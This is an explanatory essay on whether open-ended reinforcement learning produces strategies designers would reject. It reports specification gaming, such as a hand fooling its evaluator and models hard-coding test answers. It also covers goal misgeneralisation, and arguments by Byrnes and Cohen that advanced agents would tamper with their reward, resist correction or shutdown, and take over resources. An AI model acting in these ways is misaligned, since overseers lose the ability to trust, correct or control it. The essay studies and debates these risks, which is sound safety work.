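# Whether open-ended reinforcement learning produces strategies its designers would reject

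## Reward, proxies and open-ended search

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots, and as one stage in training the language models behind chatbots. Designers write the rule that assigns the reward, and the rule rarely covers everything they care about. A program that searches widely for high scores may therefore settle on a strategy that its designers would reject and try to remove once they saw it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how far designers can prevent it. Much of the disagreement depends on how they define a few terms.

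### How the training works

Researchers call the learning program the agent and everything it interacts with the environment. At each step of training, the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a single number, the reward. For a chess program, the situation is the position on the board and the action is a move. The reward function, usually a piece of code, computes the reward. The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, and training adjusts those settings to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

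The agent has to try actions and see what happens, because nobody tells it which action was right. It collects reward by repeating what has worked, but it discovers better actions only by trying things that may not work, so every training method has to balance the two. The consequences of an action can also come late, as when a good chess move leads to a win forty moves later.

For that reason training aims at the total reward over time, which researchers call the return. Most systems count later rewards for less. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return is

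G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives after a delay of 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of a point now. A steady income of one point per step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 points. A value of γ near 0 yields an agent that chases only the next reward. A value near 1 yields one that will give up reward today for more of it much later.

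### The reward and the true objective

The true objective is what the designers actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sometimes the reward function matches it exactly. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of chess, with a reward of 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for any other. A player protects the queen only because it helps to win, so the queen needs no reward of its own. Van Roy holds that writing down an accurate reward is difficult, and perhaps impossible, outside such narrow domains. Designers then use a proxy reward, a reward function that matches the true objective only in part.

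Designers sometimes avoid rewarding the true objective, even when they could write it down, because the agent fails to learn from it. Reddy, Celani and colleagues found this in 2016 when they trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. The glider did not learn when they rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height gained, but it did when they rewarded it at every step for the speed and acceleration of the rising air around it. Reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps or good conduct, is also meant to help the agent learn.

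A proxy reward can also go badly wrong. Van Roy describes a toy world in which the agent spends most of its time in a waiting area, where the reward is 0. Now and then it can move to a halfway point, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there to a goal worth a large sum M, after which it returns to the waiting area. The best policy passes through the halfway point without stopping. Suppose a designer gives the halfway point a proxy reward of M/20 per step because it lies on the way to the goal. If the wait averages 100 steps, a full trip now earns roughly M/97 per step, while staying at the halfway point earns M/20. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore stays there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible in the toy world.

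A more general theorem in the same notes shows that however slightly the proxy mixes up means and ends, a large enough M and a long enough wait produce the same outcome. The toy world was designed to produce that outcome, so it shows only that a slight error can be ruinous, not how often that happens. Something close to it has happened in practice, though. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the reward came from people's choices between short stretches of play. The character must climb a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent climbed the ladder and stalled at the top.

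### Goodhart's law

Economists have met a version of this problem. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money the public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on lending, reasoning that interest rates alone could keep the money supply steady. Lending and broad money then surged in 1972 and 1973, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

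In his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that similar relationships broke down in most developed countries. The one that failed most badly was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship for the narrower measure, which the Bank had not picked, remained stable. He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, which said that an observed statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it to control something. The conference paper reappeared in the collection *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). The best-known wording came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

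In reinforcement learning, Goodharting means optimising a proxy so far that the true objective stops improving and gets worse. The analogy with monetary policy is loose, because the regularity Goodhart described failed when banks and borrowers changed their behaviour, whereas in training the agent itself changes under constant, direct pressure to raise the proxy. Goodhart stated his law half in jest, in a footnote, as a remark about a tendency, and it doesn't specify how far a proxy can be optimised before the damage starts. Researchers have since proposed formal definitions of a hackable reward.

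### Two different failures

Specification gaming, which many sources call reward hacking, means scoring highly on the written reward while failing its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, the arm flipped the red one over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

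Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent's behaviour fits the reward in training but the agent pursues a different goal in new situations. It can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe the reward it was receiving.

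In goal misgeneralization, unlike an ordinary breakdown, the agent keeps its skills. Shah and colleagues caused an ordinary breakdown by turning an agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trace goal misgeneralization to features of the environment that accompany reward during training but not later. An agent that has learned to follow such a feature can still move competently, but in the wrong direction.

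The two failures need different fixes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, and an agent trained only on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields, at the expense of apples, after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without changing the reward. Longer episodes would not have stopped the Lego arm from flipping the block.

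Many people described the lying and cheating of o3, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, as reward hacking. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the examples came from ordinary use, where there is no reward to hack. The label would fit if o3 had earned reward in training for similar answers, but outsiders did not know whether it had.

### Search, imitation and planning

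How far an agent can exploit a flawed reward depends on how it learns its strategies. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce examples of human behaviour, such as recorded games or written text. The system can recombine what it has been shown, but it is unlikely to find a loophole that no human ever used. In open-ended search, the agent may discover any strategy that scores, whether or not it resembles known human play. Game-playing systems often combine open-ended search with self-play, in which the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself and so always has opponents at its own level.

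This kind of freedom produces both results people admire and results they regret. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. They concede that they have no objective way to tell where a given solution falls on that spectrum. They also point out that someone who uses Atari games only to test a learning algorithm can welcome a loophole, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve its specified objective. Whether a strategy is unwanted therefore depends on the designers' purpose.

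Most current language models get their behaviour from both imitation and reinforcement learning. Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, attributes it mainly to imitation, because the models learn first and most from human text. Others would give reinforcement learning more weight, and how far the evidence from game-playing agents applies to language models depends a good deal on who is right.

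A model-free agent learns by trial and has no model of how the world will respond. It acts, observes the reward, and adjusts its policy, so it must stumble on a loophole at least once before training can reinforce it. A model-based agent has or learns a model that predicts the next situation and reward. It can compare courses of action before taking any of them, so it may find a loophole by planning.

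Better planning does not correct a mistaken goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned, systematically biased estimate of reward. Improving the world model makes the agent less clumsy in new situations, but also more competent at reaching the wrong goal. Byrnes notes a related problem with most model-based methods, which is that a part of the reward function that has never been triggered does not affect the agent's current plans. A robot that has never broken a vase may plan as if breaking vases carried no penalty, even though the code contains one.

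### An invented boat race

The following example is invented, though a real boat-racing agent did something very similar. The designers want a boat to finish a race, and they guide its learning by giving points for hitting targets along the course. Racing properly takes 100 steps and earns 1.2 points per step. A lagoon off to one side has targets that reappear after each hit, and a boat that circles there earns 3 points per step until the episode reaches its 1,000-step limit. The discount factor is 0.99.

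| Strategy | Points per step | Steps | Plain total | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 1.2 | 100 | 120 | about 76 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | about 300 |

The last column uses the formula for a steady reward that stops after n steps: points per step × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). This gives 1.2 × 63.4 for the race and 3 × almost 100 for the lagoon. Circling is worth about four times as much, so an agent that finds both strategies and compares them correctly will circle.

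A bonus for finishing would fix this only if it exceeded about 612 points. The bonus arrives at step 100, when a point counts for only 0.366, so a bonus of B adds 0.366B to the value of racing, and racing wins only if 76 + 0.366B exceeds 300. A bonus of 500, over four times what the boat earns from targets in a whole race, would bring racing up to about 259, and the boat would still circle. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bonus would have to exceed roughly 6,100 points, because a reward 100 steps away would count for almost nothing.

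A given boat will not necessarily end up in the lagoon. An agent trained to copy human racers would probably race, and one that explores little might learn the course, find that it beats driving at random, and stay with it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would miss it. If so, a flaw in the reward function can go unnoticed with a weak learner and become a problem when someone improves only the learner.

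### Three claims that often travel together

People who tell stories like the boat's tend to slide between three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that if some strategy outscores the intended one and the agent's search reaches it, training will push the agent towards it. The boat arithmetic supports this, and the Lego arm is an example. The claim could be true even if most rewards have no loophole that an agent can reach.

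A stronger claim is that unwanted strategies are the usual result of strong search. Anecdotes are poor evidence for this because it is a claim about frequency. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020, but people report such cases because they are striking, and nobody was counting the training runs in which the agent did roughly what its designers hoped. Evidence has to come from comparisons, such as the same task under stronger and weaker search, or from a theoretical reason to think that loopholes nearly always exist.

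The third claim, that all this is dangerous, depends on what the agent can affect. Byrnes holds all three claims, and his essay shows that the third needs an extra premise. He retells the story of a program, evolved to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an endless board, that learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed. He calls this harmless because the program could affect nothing outside its game and the programmers could patch each exploit as it appeared. He is alarmed by the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad, human-like competence, that plans in the real world. Such a system could foresee an attempt to correct it and act to prevent it. A reader can accept everything about the tic-tac-toe program and reject that last step, or think gaming is rare and still worry about a single case in a system that nobody could switch off.

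## The argument that unwanted strategies are the likely result

Byrnes's fear of an agent that resists correction rests on a more basic argument, that open-ended search will normally turn up strategies its designers would reject. He laid it out in 2026 as a series of questions and answers. It covers any agent that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning, by searching through possible plans, or by both, and in his terms it runs roughly like this:

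1. These algorithms look for whatever scores highest on an objective. Engineers built them to do that, and they do it whenever they work well enough to impress anyone.
2. The objective has to reach the computer as code, or as a trained model that turns a situation into a number. Either way it contains much less than the designers mean. Nobody knows how to write a function about the real world that would lead to good outcomes if an agent ruthlessly maximised it.
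3. No step of the algorithm refers to what the designers had in mind. The computer runs the code they wrote.
4. People want these agents because they can come up with plans that nobody has thought of.
5. The unwanted plans therefore arrive by the same route as the wanted ones.
6. For an agent able to act in the real world, some unwanted plans help with almost any goal. It does better if nobody can shut it down or change its goals, and if it has copies of itself and plenty of resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

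Byrnes concludes that this recipe naturally produces an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die. The agent needn't be a perfect maximiser or want only one thing. An agent that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as bad for people as one that wanted only paperclips, because it still wouldn't care about people.

### Where the weight falls

Byrnes tests a proposed reward by putting the words "ruthlessly maximise" in front of it. If an agent is rewarded whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button, ruthlessly maximising button presses might lead it to kidnap the supervisor's children, even though the reward sounds as though it would teach helpfulness. Proposals to reward "cooperation" or "flourishing" can't yet be tested this way, since nobody has specified the code that would compute those rewards.

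Designers can instead train a model to recognise good outcomes and use its output as the reward. Byrnes worries that a strong search will find the inputs on which the model is most wrong. When researchers search for the image that a classifier rates most highly, they get something bizarre, or something that looks like static if they don't constrain neighbouring pixels to be similar. Krakovna and colleagues describe a milder case in which people judged the outcomes. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool the human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera.

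The first three steps show that training does not favour a strategy because it is the intended one, but they do not establish how often the highest-scoring strategy is also acceptable. In chess the reward is exactly right, so a surprising plan that wins is a good plan, and steps 1, 3 and 4 all hold without any harm. The conclusion therefore depends on step 2, the claim that no available reward for real-world conduct is close enough to what designers want. Byrnes supports this claim mainly by inviting people to propose a reward and explaining how maximising it would go wrong. The failure of the proposals he has seen is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence about what a particular agent with a fairly good reward would do.

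Krakovna and colleagues accept the same dependence but draw a more conditional conclusion. They argue that whether a search produces a Move 37 or a flipped Lego block depends on whether the specification is correct. The specification, as they define it, includes the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment. Researchers have to get better at specifying tasks as fast as algorithms improve.

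They also explain that this is hard because many errors are assumptions the designer doesn't notice making, which supports Byrnes's argument. Someone who builds a system to optimise road traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently clever agent could discover that the assumption is false. Designers will make more such assumptions as tasks become more complex.

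### The dilemma about unfamiliar plans

An obvious remedy is to penalise plans unlike anything in the agent's training, because the reward is least trustworthy for them. Byrnes replies that unfamiliar plans are the main reason for building such agents, and that a high penalty stops the agent from producing new ideas. He expects that people will eventually find the results disappointing and lower the penalty, which brings the original problem back.

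Invented numbers show when the dilemma bites. Suppose an agent picks the plan with the highest value of

score − λ × unfamiliarity

where λ is the weight of the penalty. It has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Score | Unfamiliarity | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 3 | Value at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Brilliant | 18 | 4 | 14 | 6 | −2 |
| Loophole | 30 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

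The agent takes the loophole until λ reaches 4, and the brilliant plan falls behind the ordinary one well before that, so no value of λ makes the agent choose the brilliant plan. If the loophole's unfamiliarity were much higher, at 12, the agent would choose the brilliant plan at any λ between 1.5 and 2.

The dilemma holds when loopholes score better than good ideas and are about as unfamiliar, but it weakens when loopholes are more unfamiliar. Byrnes gives no general reason to expect the first case. Even in the second, designers would have to find a narrow range of settings without knowing in advance which plans were loopholes and which were good ideas.

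### Interfering with the source of reward

The arguments above assume that the reward measures the wrong thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that unwanted behavior would follow even if it measured the right thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already raised the possibility that a board-game agent could tamper with the sensor that counts its score, and that an agent whose reward came from a person would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Many researchers call such behavior wireheading. The 2022 paper tries to state the conditions under which it would happen.

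Michael Cohen explained the reasoning on a podcast, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, and suppose the number reports, without error, how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and a computer passes the result to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far. On the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen chose the names because the camera is nearer to the agent's own computation.)

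The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The number on the paper comes through as reward, so the distal model is false. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera sees. The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in turn:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
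2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of gathering information.
3. It has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would probably let it take over the source of its reward, against human opposition if need be.
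6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

The third and fourth assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.6 points per step, control of the camera earns 1, and running the test loses the agent 10 points of reward. If the agent gives the proximal model probability p and will act for H more steps, testing gains it about 0.4 × p × H points on average, minus the 10 lost. With p at 1 per cent and H at a million, the average gain before subtracting the 10 is 4,000 points, so the agent tests. With p at one in a billion, it is 0.0004 points, so the agent does not test.

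Cohen thinks chess programs are in that last position. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer and a simulated game. A program that can only move pieces could hardly run the test anyway.

Discounting has a similar effect. With γ at 0.99, a steady reward is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted steps of it, so at p = 1 per cent the test gains 0.4 of a point and loses 10. The gain exceeds the loss only when γ is above about 0.9996. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would leave the camera alone.

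The last two assumptions lead from tampering to catastrophe. One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory to show a high reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so any plan for lasting reward has to deal with them as well. The agent would also never reach a point where it had done enough. If it could cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would, for instance by building a defence against comets. Such projects would use energy that people need to grow food. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

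Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He expects an agent rewarded when its supervisor smiles to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be kind. The smile is an easier concept to learn than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly.

### How well the tampering argument holds up

Designers can try to break the assumptions one at a time, and Cohen has designed an agent to break the second. In an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter argue that an ordinary rational agent would try wireheading to see whether it worked. A pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. In one of those models, reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and tampering would leave them dissatisfied, so the agent doesn't try it. The pessimistic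 agent presumably faces Byrnes's dilemma, because it would also reject a brilliant plan that some plausible model rates badly.

The third assumption may also be open to challenge. A host suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that this only makes the proximal model a little more complicated, since reward becomes whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He would like people to investigate whether enough changes of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it.

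*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had already worked out design principles meant to remove an agent's reason to tamper. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and the conclusion he and Cohen draw therefore applies to agents built in the standard way and may not hold for agents built differently.

Experiments have tested little of this argument. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself, and reports that "empirical demonstrations remain limited". *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) adds a demonstration with agents that earn reward by relieving built-in needs. The agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved.

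That result is consistent with the general worry but fits Cohen's mechanism poorly. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked, so the agents settled for an easy source of reward when a better one was available. A stronger search might have removed the problem.

Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take over, because they would lose reward if people caught them misbehaving and shut them down. The shortage of demonstrations is therefore consistent with his argument, but it means the case rests almost entirely on whether his assumptions are realistic. He says agents advanced enough to satisfy them could plausibly be 80 years away, though he thinks that unlikely.

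### Would a clever agent understand what was meant?

Byrnes argues that a system might know what its designers wanted and still not pursue it, because the code still determines its reward. He is answering the common objection that a system clever enough to outwit its designers would be clever enough to know what they wanted. He compares the system to humans visited by aliens who say that they created humanity but made a mistake, because people were supposed to eat their children. Humans would understand the aliens' intention but would fight rather than accept the correction.

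Cohen answers that if the designers type "make the world better" into the agent's computer, somebody still has to write the procedure that uses this text, along with the agent's actions and observations, to choose its next action. He thinks such a procedure is possible, but he hadn't seen a convincing proposal.

He gave that answer when ChatGPT was new, and it now holds up only in part. A language model takes text instructions as input and often does roughly what they ask, which partly answers the question of where the text goes for such systems. Byrnes can reply that this competence comes from imitation, which he excludes from his argument.

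Designers might also use a language model as the judge, so that an agent earns reward when the judge decides it has done what they meant. Byrnes expects that a resourceful person who was paid to get the highest possible ratings from such a judge, and had years to practise, would become very good at manipulating it. If he is right, the reward would depend on what the designers meant, but a strong enough agent could still earn it by fooling the judge. Experiments are needed to show how quickly that happens and whether designers can keep strengthening the judge.

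### Would laws and markets keep it cooperative?

The other common objection is that even if the agents are indifferent to people, it doesn't matter. Many self-interested companies behave tolerably well because breaking the law and cheating customers costs them money, and an agent in the same economy would also benefit from cooperating.

Byrnes accepts this for the early period, when he expects good behaviour to benefit such systems, and expects them to do useful work and earn their owners a great deal of money. But he argues that these conditions won't last. Once the systems are numerous and capable enough to take what they want without people's cooperation, they lose the incentive to behave well. He compares this to choosing a business partner or a spouse. People care whether the other person is kind or only acting kindly, because circumstances may change.

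A refined version of the objection is that groups of sincerely cooperative agents would outcompete groups of backstabbers, which may be how human kindness evolved. Byrnes replies that competition can favour kind agents only if someone has built one, and he thinks nobody knows how. He also thinks artificial agents could cooperate without kindness, for example through enforceable contracts or by being copies of the same program.

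Cohen also argues that rival agents of equal strength would have little reason to fight, since a defence against comets would protect both their rewards, and strong reason to strike a deal that leaves people out. On the podcast Hear This Idea, a host objected that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but did not accept that rival systems would therefore hold each other in check indefinitely. He pictured two of them competing for people's trust until one made a mistake and the other gained a lasting advantage.

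Neither side has much evidence. The objection describes present conditions accurately. The reply depends on a forecast that artificial agents will one day no longer need human cooperation. A reader who doubts that forecast can accept Byrnes's first five steps and still expect laws and markets to keep working.

### What Byrnes does not claim

Byrnes calls this way of building advanced AI terrifying, but not certain to end in disaster. He compares it to space travel, in which people sit on top of a thousand tons of burning fuel after working out how it can go wrong. He thinks a solution probably exists, and he spends his research time looking for it.

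His main reason for hope also complicates his argument. He argues that human brains choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people are not ruthless most of the time. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that evolution produced and nobody yet knows how to copy. If he is right about brains, the method alone doesn't produce ruthlessness, and the outcome depends on the kind of reward people pair with it.

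He also mostly excludes today's language models from the argument, because he attributes their behaviour mainly to imitation. He gives little weight to the later stage of training, in which a model earns reward for answers that a program can check, though he thinks it pushes the models somewhat towards ruthlessness. If that stage matters more than he thinks, his argument applies to more of the systems people already use.

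### Who is building such agents

Byrnes thinks several organisations are pursuing the kind of system he fears, chiefly Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab and AMI Labs. He also includes thousands of academic researchers and the brain-inspired work at Astera, his own employer. The first three fit his description to different degrees.

Ineffable Intelligence fits it closely. David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo, runs the London company. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of the venture firm Sequoia summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." As investors, they have reason to make the plan sound bold, but the aim matches Silver's own. *Ineffable Intelligence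 adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Four of the six new recruits are Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind, and three of those worked with him on AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*.

Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, founded a smaller venture, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his belief that "intelligence is created and maintained from run-time experience". The lab's algorithms are meant to learn as they go, without storing or replaying data, and its most ambitious goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts of power. Before founding the lab, Sutton gave a talk whose abstract, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes a model-based agent that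 never stops learning. It sets itself subtasks, learns to solve them, models the results and plans with those models. This agent fits both halves of Byrnes's category, and Byrnes has criticised Silver and Sutton's ideas about keeping such agents safe.

AMI Labs, the venture of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, belongs on the list because of its interest in planning. It says it is building world models, which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what happens next, and it wants systems that can "reason and plan". Byrnes's argument covers planners as well as reward learners, since a planner also needs an objective that somebody has to write down or train. The company lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties it is aiming for.

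## Arguments that unwanted strategies are not inevitable

Cohen's agent tampers with the camera because it plans to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes that premise. Sutton's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that this definition describes the training, and that no definition can settle what the trained agent wants. Readers can easily make the mistake of inferring from it that the agent wants the signal.

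### What reward does to an agent

The point is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and use no model of the world. After the agent has acted, the training program changes the policy's settings, θ, by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline, often roughly the agent's usual reward, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes an action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

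R appears in the formula only as a multiplier on the step. The policy need not receive R as an input, and the update contains no description of reward for the agent to aim for. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has connotations of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

The update also acts only on what the agent has done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance per episode of seizing control of its reward channel, which would give it 100 times the normal reward. Over a million episodes of training, it would do so in only about one run in 1,000. In the other runs, that reward would have no influence on what the agent becomes, although an agent that wanted reward and knew about the option would take it at once.

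Turner claims that training strengthens whatever ways of thinking and acting came before reward. The agent might end up wanting to finish races, hit targets, or get some mix of things that used to go along with reward. Turner's essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is to eat a pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training.

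### Gaming a test without wanting the score

By 2025 language models were cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his argument. In a reassessment that December, he answered that it had not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had used the name "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected test answers into a program instead of code that works them out. The other is pursuing the reward itself, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it so that it always returns the maximum value.

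Turner accepts that leading models often take shortcuts such as writing in the answers, and argues that almost everything people have observed is of this kind. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also doubts that behaviour alone can reveal a motive. A model that writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward" might be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what its training text says about AI systems. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

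The reassessment did concede that one of Turner's 2022 arguments fails for language models. Turner had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began seeking it early in training, when it would not yet know that reward existed. People, similarly, come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and then act it out.

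He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to, but still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He has published conditions that would prove him wrong. Someone would have to show that standard training, with no instruction to maximise reward, produces an agent that chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

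If Turner is right, the definition of reinforcement learning is not enough to support Cohen's conclusion that agents will seize their own reward. Cohen also needs a premise about how agents come to represent reward. Turner's argument doesn't rule out ordinary loopholes, and he didn't intend it to. Circling earns the boat in the lagoon more points than racing, so once the boat has tried it, the update makes circling more likely, whether or not the boat wants points.

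### Agents that plan

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, fits Turner's picture less well. Its neural network estimates how good a position is, and a tree search works through possible continuations before each move. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued against Turner that such a system does optimise reward. When the search reaches the end of a game, it passes the actual result back up the tree, so with enough searching the true results replace the network's guesses. Gwern regards the network as a cache, a store of earlier work that saves time without changing what the system calculates.

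Gwern also points out that programs of this type give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A search that counts only wins would play this way, but an agent that had merely learned to value capturing pieces would not.

Turner replied that the learned estimates do most of the optimising in AlphaZero. He agrees that a system aims at reward when most of its optimising comes from explicit search on an explicit reward, as in AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

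Chess can't settle this, because AlphaZero never faces a position in which it could collect the reward without winning. Gwern's argument is strongest as search grows without limit, but a planner in the open world can rarely search far enough to reach an outcome as clear as checkmate, so it would have to rely on learned estimates more than a chess program does. Planning still removes the protection in the one-in-a-billion example above, because a planner can adopt a strategy it has never tried.

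Byrnes partly agrees with Turner. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he notes that planning agents generally judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, which can differ from the reward function. For example, people refuse to try an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would score it highly. Some people who are already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to match their values.

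An artificial agent that did the equivalent would not be a reward optimizer, but its designers would still have lost control of what it wanted. Byrnes's concern therefore holds even if Turner is right. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he accepts that trained agents may want things other than the exact reward. He fears that they won't care about people.

Byrnes thinks a trained agent could end up wanting nothing in particular, but that developers would treat this as a defect and keep working until they fixed it, because achieving something like a moon landing requires wanting to achieve it. He suspects that he and researchers who share Turner's reasoning often talk past each other, because much of their discussion concerns agents that do not plan.

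### Adjusting the reward as the agent learns

Silver and Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience, with human examples a small part of the total. They accept that an agent will pursue the signal its designers give it, and propose to keep changing the signal. The proposal matters in practice because Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which, Kahn reports, wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

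"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to training in which people judge an agent's actions before anyone has seen the results. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what the expert already recognises as good, whereas someone who eats the cake can reward a recipe no expert would have picked. The paper favours "grounded" rewards, signals that come from the world after the agent has acted, such as heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

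One such signal would make a poor general assistant, so they add a layer on top. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and outputs the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for someone learning Spanish it might return exam results. If x₁ to xₙ are the measured signals, a simplified version is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

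The agent learns whatever policy earns the most reward r. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and an outer process adjusts the weights w to raise that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback optimised at the top level and the measured signals at the lower level.

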